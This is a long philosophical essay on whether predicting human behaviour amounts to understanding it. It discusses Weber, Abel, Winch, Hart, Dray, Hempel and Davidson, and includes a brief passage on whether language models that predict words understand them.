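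Weber defined a motive more loosely than he needed to, as a complex of meaning that seems an adequate ground for the conduct "to the actor himself or to the observer". A consideration that seems a good ground to the observer may have played no part in the actor's decision. It might then be a normative reason, but not the agent's own. Averages raise a similar problem. The textbook chapter *Understanding social action* describes Monsieur Rouget, whose vote for the communists one could have predicted from statistics with high probability. On the chapter's reading of Weber, understanding his vote requires a theory that makes sense of it and evidence that he is an average communist voter. But Rouget might vote as the average communist does for reasons that other communist voters don't share. Peter Winch later objected to the idea that statistics could check an interpretation at all.

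### Does empathy explain or only suggest?

Hempel discussed Verstehen briefly in his 1942 article on history. He agreed that historians often put themselves in the place of the people they study, but he regarded this as a way of finding hypotheses. He thought it unnecessary, because a historian who can't imagine being a paranoid ruler may still explain what the ruler did from what psychologists know about paranoia. He also thought that imagining someone's position, however vividly, could not replace the laws that every explanation needs.

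The sociologist Theodore Abel argued the point in more detail in "The Operation Called *Verstehen*" (1948). In his example, the temperature suddenly drops one April day, and a man sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop wood, light a fire and go back to work. The man concludes that his neighbour felt cold and wanted to get warm. He observed the weather and the fire, but he supplied the feeling of cold himself, along with a maxim from his own experience that people who feel cold look for warmth.

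Abel's second case is statistical. In farming communities, the number of marriages falls when the crops fail. Most people see why at once: a bad harvest lowers farmers' incomes, the loss makes them anxious, and anxious people put off new commitments. Again, the observer has measured only the crop failure and the fall in marriages, and has supplied the steps between them from experience.

According to Abel, the sense that such a connection is obvious shows only that it is possible. The neighbour may have felt warm and wanted to burn some old letters. In the farming case, statistics established the link, and they would have done so even if nobody had been able to make sense of it. In Abel's view, verstehen adds no knowledge because it applies maxims the observer already believed. It can reassure people who find some behaviour strange, and it can give researchers hunches, which they must then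 test by experiment or statistics.

Abel's case is stronger because people can often make sense of the opposite result too, so the ease of finding an interpretation is poor evidence that it is correct. If marriages had risen after crop failures, observers might have said that hard times drive couples to share a household.

Defenders of Verstehen reply that Abel's tests already depend on it. *Understanding social action* points out that we need one interpretation of what we see to know that a human body has its arm in the air, and a second to know that someone is waving goodbye. Similarly, anyone compiling figures on marriages has to know what the couple, the officials and the guests take themselves to be doing, because a record of their bodily movements would not be enough. Without some Verstehen, the researcher could not describe the acts that the statistics are meant to count.

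The reply is right, but it concerns only what Weber called direct understanding, by which we know that the neighbour is lighting a fire. Abel's doubts mostly concern explanatory understanding, by which we say that he lit it to get warm. One can accept that observers must understand an action to describe it and still ask for evidence about the motive. Leach reaches a different compromise in *Historical Explanation and Value-Neutrality*, a 1965 thesis that defends the covering-law model. He calls the subjective judgement that empathy theorists prize "important but mislocated". He argues that it gives an explanation no extra force, but that historians need judgement to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, which depends partly on how much a mistake would matter.

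### Taylor on prediction

In "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that the study of human beings relies on interpretation at every stage, and that nobody should judge it by its predictions. Practices such as voting and negotiating partly consist of the ideas that participants have about them, so researchers have no uninterpreted data against which to test their interpretations. They can support one interpretation of a practice only by appealing to others.

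Taylor gave three reasons for not expecting such a science to predict. Researchers can't isolate human affairs from outside interference, the way astronomers can in effect treat the solar system as closed. They also can't describe people's attitudes as precisely as physical quantities can be measured, and a slightly different description may lead to a different forecast. His most fundamental reason was that human beings define themselves, and when they adopt new concepts they change what there is to explain. A twelfth-century monk could not have predicted a strike ballot, because nobody then had the concept of a trade union. Taylor thought we can often make sense of such changes afterwards, even though nobody could have foreseen them.

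The third argument is strong against forecasts of what a society will be like in two hundred years, but it gives little reason to exempt an interpretation from short-term prediction. If someone says that the colleague leaves to catch the bus, everyone involved already has the concepts of a bus and a strike, and the interpretation implies something about what he will do when the drivers strike. If such predictions are repeatedly wrong, the interpretation can't be defended by appealing to human self-definition.

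Critics have also objected that Taylor leaves no way to settle disputes between interpretations. If the only support for an interpretation is other interpretations, two people who see a practice differently may have nothing neutral to appeal to. Taylor accepted much of this. He said that someone who fails to see the force of an interpretation may lack the necessary insight, and may even have to change as a person to acquire it. He did propose that the better interpretation is the one whose holder can make sense of both views when the rival cannot. But both sides can usually claim to pass this test. A Marxist can explain a liberal's view of wage bargaining as the product of class interest, and the liberal can attribute the Marxist's view to resentment. Letters, private remarks and later conduct can still count against one side more than the other. Conduct that someone correctly expected on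 the basis of an interpretation is useful evidence because the interpretation could not have been adjusted to fit it.

### Predicting by simulation

Around 1900, philosophers hailed empathy as the method uniquely suited to the human sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they then almost entirely neglected it until a debate began about how people ordinarily work out what others think. Many philosophers and psychologists in that debate held that people use a theory of mind, a largely unspoken body of generalisations about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In 1986 Jane Heal and Robert Gordon independently proposed an alternative, now called simulation theory, which holds that people use their own capacity to reason as a model of someone else's.

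To simulate another person, we first imagine the situation as they see it, adjusting for differences between what they know and want and what we do. We then reason about what to do as if deciding for real, but attribute the decision to them instead of acting on it. Gordon gave the example of chess players who picture the board from the opponent's side and choose a move as if those pieces were their own. Heal stressed that this reasoning is about the world and not about the other person's mind. We can predict a competent friend's answer to a sum by doing the sum ourselves, without a psychological theory of our friend.

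Doing the sum oneself predicts the right answer, but Weber had noted that a causal account must also cover typical mistakes. Critics of simulation theory make a similar point using an experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer arranged for office workers to be sold one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while those who had not chosen theirs wanted $1.96. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that this result surprises most people, but shouldn't if they predict others' behaviour by running their own decision-making. Simulationists can reply that imagining the choice of a ticket lacks something that actually choosing one provides. Heal limits her claim to cases where one thought gives grounds for the next, so quirks like this need another explanation.

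When simulation works, it supplies reasons for the behaviour as well as a forecast. A friend who simulates the colleague might think, "The bus goes at 5:20 and the stop is eight minutes away, so I had better leave at 5:10." Each step is a consideration in favour of leaving, and the friend can't reach the prediction without going through them. The observer's record yields the same time but contains no such considerations. Running an exact copy of the colleague would also give the right time, whether or not anyone followed his reasoning. The friend can also revise the forecast if the timetable changes, which the record alone doesn't allow.

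These may not be the *colleague's* reasons. The friend had to supply the bus as a starting assumption, and could have reached 5:10 just as easily by starting from the nursery's closing time. Someone who predicts the time correctly by simulation has found one way a sensible person could have decided to leave then, but still needs other evidence that the colleague decided that way.

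## Rules and regularities: Winch's argument

Weber used statistics to check whether an interpretation of people's conduct was correct. The British philosopher Peter Winch (1926–1997) thought this gave statistics too much authority. In *The Idea of a Social Science and its Relation to Philosophy* (1958), he argued that researchers must already understand a social activity before they can find regularities in it, and that someone could predict very accurately what people will do without understanding what they are doing. He built on Collingwood and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, Lagerspetz and Ahlskog say the book went against the mood of its time, when many researchers hoped to measure attitudes and predict the effects of social reforms with methods like those of the natural sciences.

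### When are two acts the same?

Winch was arguing against John Stuart Mill, who thought that the study of society was a science like any other, with a more complicated subject. On Mill's view, people understand an institution when they have observed regularities in its members' behaviour and stated them as generalisations. Winch's reply has four steps:

1. A regularity is the same kind of event happening again on the same kind of occasion.
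2. Whether two events are of the same kind depends on a rule for judging sameness.
3. In physics, the rules for judging sameness belong to the physicists. In the study of social life, they belong to the people whom the researcher is studying.
4. A researcher who finds a regularity in a social activity must therefore already understand the rules of that activity.

No two events are alike in every respect, so anyone who calls two events funerals is counting some features and ignoring others, such as the mourners, hymns and weather. Winch used the word "rule" for the standard of which features count, because people can apply it wrongly. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, finds this part of Winch's book sound and illustrates it with the example of Mount Everest. Recognising Everest as a mountain is an achievement, which it could not be if there were no way of getting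 it wrong.

Physicists have to learn such rules too. Winch remarked that a visitor who knew no nuclear physics would gain nothing from watching John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton bombard lithium with hydrogen, because he would not know what "bombard" meant there. But only the physicists follow these rules, since lithium atoms don't classify anything. When a sociologist studies a religion, the worshippers also follow rules, and their rules determine what counts as doing the same thing.

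Winch's example is the parable of the Pharisee and the Publican in Luke's Gospel. The Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men, while the Publican, a tax collector, asks God to have mercy on him as a sinner. Whether they are doing the same kind of thing depends on what prayer is, which Winch called a religious question. A sociologist counting prayers in the temple should record two if congratulating oneself in God's presence is prayer, and one if it isn't. Either way, the standard for counting comes from religion rather than sociology.

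A bystander could avoid the question by instead counting, say, men who stand in the temple with their lips moving. This would be an ordinary regularity, and last week's count might predict next week's very well. But the count would also include a man rehearsing a speech, so it would not be a finding about prayer. Winch's conclusion therefore holds for regularities in what people *do*, described as they would recognise it, but not for every pattern in their movements.

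Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* describes how the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a similar argument against *The Civic Culture* (1963), in which Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba compared political attitudes across countries. Italians had ranked their government lower among the things they were proud of than British respondents had, and Almond and Verba inferred that Italians were less committed to what their government did. MacIntyre replied that the two groups did not mean the same thing by "pride". Many Italians would have ranked the chastity of their female relatives high among matters of honour, while very few English people would have thought of it. The answers might still have predicted how people would vote, for example, but they could not show that Italians had less of the same attitude.

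Winch concluded that a student of society is more like an apprentice learning what engineering is than an engineer studying a machine. An engineer can find out how a machine behaves by varying the load and recording the speed. To understand a colleague, he has to know what problem she is working on and what would count as solving it. Winch allowed researchers to use technical terms that the participants have never heard. Economists speak of "liquidity preference", the wish to hold wealth as cash, though shopkeepers don't need the term. But nobody could understand it without knowing what money, profit and risk are in business.

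### Rules that nobody states

Winch used "rule" broadly. He held that people follow a rule if it makes sense to distinguish a right and a wrong way of doing what they do, even if they cannot state the rule. To vote, for instance, a person must live in a country with a parliament and a government that depends on it, and must have some idea of how the vote affects who takes office. A child who puts a slip of paper in a ballot box is not voting, even if the movements are the same as a voter's.

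Some of the rules people follow must remain unstated. Winch took this point from Wittgenstein and illustrated it with a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts "if p, then q" and "p", but refuses to conclude "q" until Achilles adds a premise connecting them to the conclusion. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise to connect all three. Pettit explains the moral: anyone who reasons has to draw conclusions at some point without consulting a further statement that permits it. Winch therefore thought Collingwood had made understanding too intellectual, because an observer who knew every thought an agent had put into words would still need to grasp how the agent goes on from them.

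Even in this broad sense, rules fit some actions better than others. Winch wrote in 1958 that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules. In a 1967 paper with the same title as Winch's book, MacIntyre asked what would be the wrong way to go for a walk. In the preface to the book's 1990 edition, Winch softened his claim and allowed that behaviour might only be *analogous*, in the relevant respects, to behaviour that follows rules. Pettit thinks the change unnecessary if people can follow rules that they can't state. But the colleague who leaves at 5:10 to catch a bus has a reason to go at that time, and no rule makes it the correct time to go. He can misread the timetable or break the firm's rule by leaving before five, but neither standard is his reason for leaving.

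### Selling wood by the area of the pile

Winch agreed with Weber that researchers must check their interpretations, but denied that statistics were the final test. He borrowed Wittgenstein's example of people who pile timber in heaps of varying height and price each heap by the area of ground it covers. They justify this by saying that anyone who buys more wood must pay more. If a visitor takes a tall, narrow heap and spreads the logs out, the sellers may agree that it is now a lot of wood and costs more.

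Suppose people charge three coins for each square metre of ground that a heap of logs covers. An observer who works this out can predict that a heap covering four square metres will cost twelve coins, however tall it is. He can also predict that if he spreads the same logs over eight square metres, the price will rise to twenty-four. He has found what the price depends on, not just something that correlates with it, as a barometer reading does with a storm. Yet he doesn't know what these people mean by "more wood", or even whether they are selling it or, for example, taxing the use of the ground. Winch granted that an observer might predict very accurately in such a case and still have no real understanding of what the people were doing.

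Someone who thinks prediction is enough for understanding can answer that this observer has predicted only prices. The observer may have no idea what the sellers would say to a buyer who offered ten coins, or whom they would call a cheat. If he could predict all of that too, he would know much of what a participant knows, and it would be harder to say what he lacked. The example shows that someone can predict one kind of behaviour without understanding it, but leaves open whether someone could predict nearly all of the sellers' behaviour and still not understand it.

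According to Winch, an observer who has misinterpreted a practice needs a better interpretation, and statistics can at most suggest that something is wrong. An anthropologist who takes a tribe's magic for a failed attempt at science will not correct his mistake by counting how often the tribe performs each rite. Winch's argument is persuasive about what a practice is, but less so about why people take part in it. To test a claim about motives, such as the one behind Gresham's law, researchers still need the figures that Weber asked for.

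Winch also criticised Weber for describing factory life in terms that leave out its meaning. Weber described workers earning and spending money as people receiving pieces of metal and handing them over for other objects. He described police returning stolen money as people in helmets bringing back the metal that someone had taken. An observer could record and predict the movements of the metal in these terms. But without the concepts of wages and theft, the description does not show why anyone turns up for work.

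### Knowing the statistics of Chinese

Winch compared the observer who predicts without understanding to someone who knows the statistics of a language. He wrote that understanding Chinese is not the same as knowing how probable the various Chinese words are. A man could know these probabilities "without knowing that he was dealing with a language at all". Winch said that to understand is to grasp the point or meaning of what someone does or says.

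Winch claims in this passage that knowing the probabilities does not amount to understanding Chinese and does not guarantee it. A clerk who has counted the characters in a stack of newspapers may know that the particle *de* is the most common and still not understand a simple sentence. The passage seems to apply to language models, which compute how likely each next token is. But it does not show that a system that has learned to predict words cannot also understand them, because it is about what understanding consists in, not how someone might acquire it.

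Winch was also thinking of much simpler statistics. A table of word frequencies gives the same probabilities whatever anyone has just said, whereas a language model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, which might be a question about train times or half of a proof. To predict the next word well in such cases, a system has to respond to much of what a reader would call the meaning of the text. Winch's remark does not settle whether such a system understands the text, as some people conclude, or has found a substitute for understanding, as others do.

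*ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, uses a comparison close to Winch's. A traveller who passes the same banner every day in a foreign country can learn the order of its words without learning what they mean, and the institute holds that ChatGPT does exactly this. But memorising one banner would not help the traveller answer a question written on another, and language models routinely answer questions that were not in their training text. Miracchi Titus, in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, also finds a problem with building models on statistics about which words occur together.

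Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, explain the success of language models without attributing mental capacities to them. In their view, common patterns of language use carry much of what words mean, and a model can capture the statistical outline of those patterns. But statistics about text reflect only part of meaning, because writing is only part of how people use language.

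Pettit takes Winch to mean that a person who understands Chinese can speak it, and that understanding an activity involves being able to take part in it. Language models can take part in a conversation in Chinese. But as Lagerspetz and Ahlskog stress, Winch thought that ways of using language have meaning only through their connections with the rest of human life, which may be a reason to doubt that a language model understands. Someone who follows Winch can ask how much of that life a speaker must share, and the answer does not depend on whether the speaker learned from statistics.

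### Treating a red light as a reason to stop

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a parallel argument about law. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes said that by "the law" he meant predictions of what the courts will in fact do. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that judges can't use the law in this way. *Understanding social action* describes a doctor who does not treat the pneumonia of a senile patient dying of cancer. A judge deciding whether the doctor is guilty needs grounds for a verdict, and predicting her own verdict would not give her any.

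Hart also pointed out that people can have an obligation even when there is no chance of punishment. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road with no camera has broken the law, although nobody will fine him.

Hart imagined an observer who watches a busy junction and reports only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The observer treats the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. He misses that drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. They accept the rule as a standard for guiding their own driving and criticising other people's, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. If a driver goes through on red, the others are surprised and also think he has done something wrong.

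The observer could also predict the criticism, for example by recording that other drivers hoot at anyone who goes through on red. Hart allowed that someone could learn enough this way to live among the drivers without getting into trouble. But the observer would know only that going through on red tends to come before hooting, as dark clouds tend to come before rain, and not that the others hoot *because* the driver broke a rule.

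Hart is clearer than Winch about how far an observer has to join in. An anthropologist can report that drivers accept a red light as a reason to stop without accepting it as one herself. She needs to understand their point of view, but she can do that even if she thinks their traffic laws are absurd.

We can know the rule without knowing why a particular driver stopped. One driver may stop because the light is red and another because he has seen a police car. Hart recognised that some people care about rules only because of the penalties, and at a well-policed junction they stop like everyone else. Watching the same drivers on an empty road would help to tell them apart, though a driver who stops there too may do so because he suspects a hidden camera.

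### Predicting decisions and inventions

Winch granted that an observer might predict people's behaviour without understanding it, but he also said that an observer who wants to predict a decision must learn the concepts in which the person sees the situation. These remarks seem to conflict, but they are consistent if the second is about predicting the decision itself and not just the behaviour that results from it. Hart's observer can predict that the cars will stop, but not that a driver will decide to obey the signal, because he doesn't know that it is a signal.

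Suppose an observer knows that someone is following the rule "start with 0 and add 2 until you reach 1,000". When the person has written 104, the observer can very safely predict that 106 will come next. He needs no record of what the person has written after 104 on other occasions, because he can work out the correct answer and assume that the person will do the same. If the person writes 108, the prediction was wrong, but 106 is still the correct answer under the rule. Saul Kripke later asked what makes it true that someone is following this rule and not another that fits all the answers so far.

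Winch also said that a failed prediction in natural science always means the scientist has made a mistake in the data, the calculation or the theory. A prediction about a decision, he thought, can fail without any mistake, because the same considerations may lead a person to decide either way. This contrast is too sharp, since a physicist who gives a radioactive atom a 90% chance of decaying within the hour has made no mistake if it doesn't decay. The decision differs from the decay because someone weighs considerations in making it.

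Rules can also leave open what to do in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Someone who knows the rule perfectly can't deduce from it whether roller skates are banned, but may still be able to predict what a court would say, for instance from how the same judge has ruled on bicycles. Winch was right that knowing the rule is not always enough for a prediction, but other evidence can make one possible.

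Winch's best case for unpredictability concerns invention. When someone asked the trumpeter Humphrey Lyttelton where jazz was going, he replied that if he knew, he would be there already. A person who could predict a new style or a new poem in full detail would already have created it. This limit is real but narrow. A critic can still predict that jazz will change, or that solos will get longer. A person who already has the new idea can also predict that someone else will reach it, as a mathematician with an unpublished proof may correctly expect a rival to find the same one. Winch nevertheless concluded that it makes no sense to speak of predicting such developments scientifically. MacIntyre also came to regard unpredictability as a "central feature of human life", a phrase that Blakely quotes.

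### When participants misdescribe what they do

Winch held that researchers have to start from the participants' concepts, but MacIntyre thought that he left too little room for disagreeing with what participants say about themselves. People, even whole groups, can sincerely misdescribe their own conduct. For example, managers may say that they promote on merit when they mostly promote people from their own old schools. A researcher has to know what the managers mean by "merit" to understand the claim, but must also look at whom they promote. Prediction is useful here, since the managers' account looks doubtful if the school someone attended predicts promotion much better than performance does.

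Hertzberg, in *The Idea of a Weltanschauung and Its Relation to Philosophy*, denies that Winch told researchers to defer to the people they study. Nobody can agree or disagree with a claim before understanding it, so the researcher's aim is to understand what people say, not to adopt it. Hertzberg imagines a survey that measures racism by asking "Are you a racist?". Many white supremacists would say no, because they take the inferiority of other races to be a plain fact. Someone appalled by racism might say yes, because she worries that she still has some prejudice. A researcher who only counted the answers would misread both. Winch wrote that researchers may go beyond the participants' unreflective understanding, provided that they start from it. MacIntyre's objection therefore works better against a common reading of Winch than against Winch's own view, though Hertzberg wishes Winch had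 said more on the subject in the book.

Pettit makes a more damaging criticism, accepting what Winch says about understanding individuals but rejecting most of what he says about societies. The sociologist Georg Simmel had claimed that parties and sects with very similar beliefs tend to hate each other especially bitterly. Winch thought we could draw this out of our existing understanding of such divisions, much as a logician draws out the principles behind arguments that people already accept. Pettit replies that if sociology worked like this, philosophers could establish by reflection alone that unemployment increases crime. Many social patterns are results that nobody intended. For example, the drivers at a junction may all know exactly what a red light means, but they couldn't work out from that why a queue forms there at 8:15.

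By 1990 Winch shared some of these doubts. In the new preface he admitted to "serious distortions" in the final chapter and called his comparison of social relations to a conversation "rather cosy", since people also govern one another by force. Hutchinson, Read and Sharrock (2008), in *There Is No Such Thing As A Social Science*, defend him against the charge of armchair reasoning by making the same charge against his opponents. They object to researchers who take a method from physics and so decide how to explain social life before looking at it, though they accept rigour and revising claims in the light of observation. Some social scientists deserve this criticism, but Simmel's claim still needs testing against the history of parties and sects.

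### Having a reason and acting on it

Winch also denied that reasons are causes. His example is a university lecturer who says he will cancel next week's lectures because he intends to go to London. The lecturer is saying that the trip makes cancelling reasonable. An observer can infer that a window will break from the fact that someone has thrown a stone at it, but the lecturer is not inferring from his travel plans that the lectures won't take place, or offering the plans as evidence for a forecast.

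This is a good account of what the lecturer is doing when he gives his reason, and it resembles Anscombe's distinction between a statement of intention and an estimate of the future. But the lecturer may also dislike his Tuesday class and, like the colleague with two motives for leaving, may have acted on only one of his reasons. Knowing the rules of an activity is not enough to tell which reason someone acted on. The rules of chess make one move better than another, but *Understanding social action* notes that a player may deliberately play badly to encourage a beginner. Someone who knows the rules can see that the move is bad, but needs to know more about the player to see why she made it.

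In his 1967 paper, MacIntyre discussed people who act on a hypnotist's suggestion after waking. Such a person may explain the act by a reason he really has, although he would have done the same thing without it. MacIntyre argued that to find out whether the reason was effective, one has to ask a causal question, namely whether having the reason made a difference to what the person did. He concluded that an agent's having a reason is the sort of thing that can be a cause.

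Binns (1972), in a hostile review of MacIntyre's essays, took this to mean that MacIntyre had decided a single methodology suits both nature and people. But MacIntyre continued to reject general laws that link feelings to behaviour. In an example that Blakely takes from a 1971 essay, an office worker might throw a colleague a surprise party out of gratitude, or out of resentment because he believes the colleague hates surprises. The party alone does not show which it was. No law links either feeling to throwing parties, but resentment can still have caused this one.

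Winch softened his position on causes in his 1990 preface. People ordinarily ask what made someone do something, and they accept answers such as "ambition" or "jealousy". He no longer objected to calling these causes, as long as nobody assumed the word meant the same thing as in mechanics. On that view, one can say that the trip to London caused the lecturer to cancel and still deny that his decision follows from a law, as the window's breaking does.

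## Acting for a reason: Dray, Hempel and Davidson

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) makes a bolder claim about causes than Winch did. He holds that reasons cause actions in the ordinary sense in which a stone breaks a window, although no strict laws connect the two. If he is right, someone could predict an action perfectly without knowing which reason caused it. The problem he was trying to solve also lay behind a dispute between William Dray and Carl Hempel about how historians explain decisions.

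### Dray's rational explanation

In 1870, at the spa of Ems, a French envoy asked King William of Prussia to promise that no prince of his family would ever take the Spanish throne. The king declined and telegraphed an account of the meeting to his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, leaving him to decide whether to publish it. Bismarck cut words from the account until the king seemed to have insulted the envoy, then published it. The French took it as a national insult and mobilised for war.

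Hempel discusses the reasons Bismarck gave in his memoirs. Bismarck wanted a war with France, partly because he thought it would unite the German states, and the army had told him that Prussia would gain nothing by waiting. He also thought that Prussia had to appear the victim, and he expected the shortened telegram to provoke the French into starting the war.

In 1957 Dray named this kind of account "rational explanation". The historian describes the situation as the agent saw it, including the agent's aims and beliefs about the available means, and shows that the act was appropriate given that view. The beliefs may be false, since the historian asks only what would have been appropriate if they had been true. The explanation relies on what Dray called a principle of action, a judgement that a certain act is the thing to do in a certain type of situation. Because the principle concerns what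 is appropriate rather than what people usually do, it could be correct even if most ministers in Bismarck's position would have lost their nerve.

Dray applied the idea to quick decisions too. If an agent saw at once what to do, the historian can construct the calculation the agent would have gone through with more time. Hempel replied that a calculation nobody made can't explain anything. He suggested that a driver in heavy traffic, for example, once had to think about each manoeuvre and has since learned to do automatically what they would choose after careful thought.

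### Hempel's schema

Hempel's main objection was that Dray's explanation does not show that the act took place. Suppose we know that Bismarck was in a certain situation and that editing the telegram was the appropriate thing to do in it. We then have grounds for believing that it would have been rational for him to edit the telegram, but not that he did edit it, because people often fail to do the rational thing. Hempel therefore added a premise about the agent and replaced Dray's principle of action with a generalisation:

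```
A was in a situation of type C
A was a rational agent
In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X
------------------------------------------------------
Therefore, A did X
```

The third premise describes how rational agents behave, not how they ought to behave. It is a general law, so the explanation again has the covering-law form. Hempel argued that the appraisal in Dray's version adds nothing to the explanation. Someone who doubts an explanation of Bismarck's act will ask whether Bismarck was inclined to think that editing the telegram was the right thing to do, not whether it really was.

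Dray had already given a reason to resist this change. He wrote in 1957 that a rational explanation aims to show that an act was "the thing to have done for the reasons given", and not just what people do on such occasions. A law about rational agents would show only that Bismarck's editing was what such agents do on such occasions. A historian could use the law to predict that he would shorten the telegram and still not see the point of shortening it.

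Dray is right that seeing the point of an act differs from expecting it. Historians also usually know that the act took place, so they seldom need an explanation to prove it. But Dray's answer does not meet a version of the objection that Hempel quotes from the philosopher John Passmore. A reason can be good, in the sense that the agent could cite it to justify the act, "without having in fact the slightest influence on us". If Bismarck had edited the telegram purely to save on printing, his hopes for German unity would still have made the editing appropriate, but an explanation based on them would be wrong.

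One difficulty for Hempel's own schema is that "the rational thing to do" may not pick out a single act. Hempel imagines someone who may draw one ball from either of two urns. The first contains platinum balls worth 1,000 units and lead balls worth 1, and the second contains gold balls worth 100 and silver balls worth 10, all in unknown proportions. A cautious rule, which compares the worst possible outcomes, favours the second urn, because silver is worth more than lead. An optimistic rule, which compares the best outcomes, favours the first. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, and Hempel doubted that anyone would find a uniquely rational one. This is also a problem for Dray, whose principles of action assume that one act is *the* thing to do.

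Another difficulty is that we work out what people believe and want partly by assuming that they are rational. If Henry puts on galoshes, we conclude he believes the streets are slushy, but only because we assume he wants dry feet. If he goes out in slippers instead, we can always conclude that he thinks the streets are dry, or that he doesn't mind wet feet. The law that rational agents do the rational thing might then be consistent with anything anyone did. Hempel answered that we sometimes have good evidence that a person forgot something he knew, overlooked part of his aim or made a mistake in reasoning, especially when tired or rushed. In such cases we keep our view of his beliefs and aims and give up the assumption that he acted rationally.

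Davidson did not think this rescued the schema. People who are not particularly rational still act for reasons, and we have to know their reasons before we can call them bad. The schema therefore requires the agent to be rational only with respect to certain beliefs and desires at a certain moment. But Davidson doubted that anyone could test for this kind of rationality except by seeing whether the agent acted on those beliefs and desires. If so, the premise that the agent was rational adds no information to the explanation.

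### Davidson's "because"

Davidson's 1963 argument starts from the kind of case that Passmore had in mind. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson called the pair a "primary reason".
2. A person can have such an attitude and belief, perform the action, and still not have acted *because* of them.
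3. An account of acting for a reason must therefore say what this "because" means.
4. Showing that the attitude and belief justify the action does not explain the "because", since they justify it equally well when they play no part in it.
5. If the attitude and belief caused the action, that would explain the "because", and nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

Davidson concluded that a primary reason is a cause of the action. The last step of his argument is more a challenge than a proof, since a good non-causal account of "because" would meet it.

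Davidson tested the argument on an example from A. I. Melden, who denied that reasons are causes. A driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. Melden thought we explain the movement by placing it in its context of roads, rules and other drivers, where it counts as signalling. Davidson replied that the context shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. The driver might have known he ought to signal but raised his arm to wave to a friend. If we say he was *intentionally* signalling, we have already assumed the connection between reason and action that we wanted to explain.

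In Davidson's example, a person poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the act. Experiments on mistaken self-report have since supported the general point that people can be wrong about why they acted. Suppose a friend knows about both desires and the poison in the cupboard, and correctly predicts everything the poisoner does, including the day, the dose and the sorrowful letter to the family afterwards. The predictions would have been the same if the poisoner had acted only out of mercy or only to be rid of Charles, so they do not show which motive led to the act.

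The friend could ask what the poisoner would have done if a doctor had found a way to relieve the pain. If he would have put the poison away, mercy was necessary for the act. But each desire may have been strong enough on its own, in which case he would have gone ahead if either one had been missing. If two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, that stone caused the break, even though the second would have broken the window anyway. If reasons are causes, there can likewise be a fact about which desire caused the poisoner to act, even when removing that desire would have made no difference to what he did.

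### Causes without strict laws

Many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes because causes require laws. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, for example, pointed out that if we say a man did something because someone threatened him, we do not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed that we know no precise laws about threats, but he held that we can know a cause without knowing the law, as Scriven did about the burst radiator.

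He also argued that the law need not use the words we use to describe the cause. Suppose the *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday, and the *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13 on Wednesday. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. A law precise enough to predict the damage would refer to such things as pressure and the strength of materials, not to hurricanes or catastrophes. In the same way, a desire can cause an action under a law that describes both in, say, neurological terms.

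In 1970 Davidson developed this idea into a theory of mind that he called anomalous monism. It combines three principles that seem to conflict:

- Mental events, such as noticing something or deciding to act, cause physical events and have physical causes.
- Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events as such.

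The first two principles imply that a strict law covers a man's decision to leave the office and the movement of his legs. The third implies that the law does not describe the decision as a decision. Davidson thought that only physics could provide strict laws, so the decision must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. The theory is a monism because it holds that mental events are physical events, and it is "anomalous" because these events fall under no strict law when we describe them in mental terms.

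Davidson's argument for the third principle depends on how we find out what people think. Suppose we try to define the belief that there is life on Mars as a tendency to say "yes" when someone asks about it. The definition works only if the person understands English, wants to answer truthfully and has heard the question, and each of these conditions involves further mental states. We can attribute a belief only as part of a set of beliefs and desires that makes reasonable sense as a whole. If new evidence makes the set incoherent, we revise it until it makes sense again. Physicists don't have to meet this requirement when they describe electrons. Davidson concluded that mental and physical descriptions of a person answer to different standards, and that no exact law could connect them.

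Davidson had some experience of testing such theories. Hempel cites with approval an experiment by Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, in which people choosing between small gambles behaved much as if they were maximising expected value as they themselves judged it. In a later experiment, Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith offered people the same pairs of options over a series of sessions, without telling them how their choices had turned out. At first many choices were inconsistent, with a person preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. By the sixth session almost all the inconsistencies had gone, so merely making choices had changed how people chose. When the experimenters treated the option each person chose most often from a pair as the real preference, they found almost no inconsistency from the start.

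Davidson took this to show how readily an interpreter finds a rational pattern in people's choices. The conclusion is fair, but the experiment does not show that strict laws are impossible. A better theory might have described how preferences settle with repetition, although Davidson could not find one and gave up experimental psychology.

### What this implies for prediction

Davidson thought that some psychological predictions are much more precise than those of meteorology, but that there is a limit to how far we can improve predictions based on beliefs and desires. Someone who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he gets the chance and no stronger desire interferes, but we often can't tell whether one will interfere until we see what he does. The law of falling bodies also has conditions, such as the absence of air, but we can check them before we drop anything.

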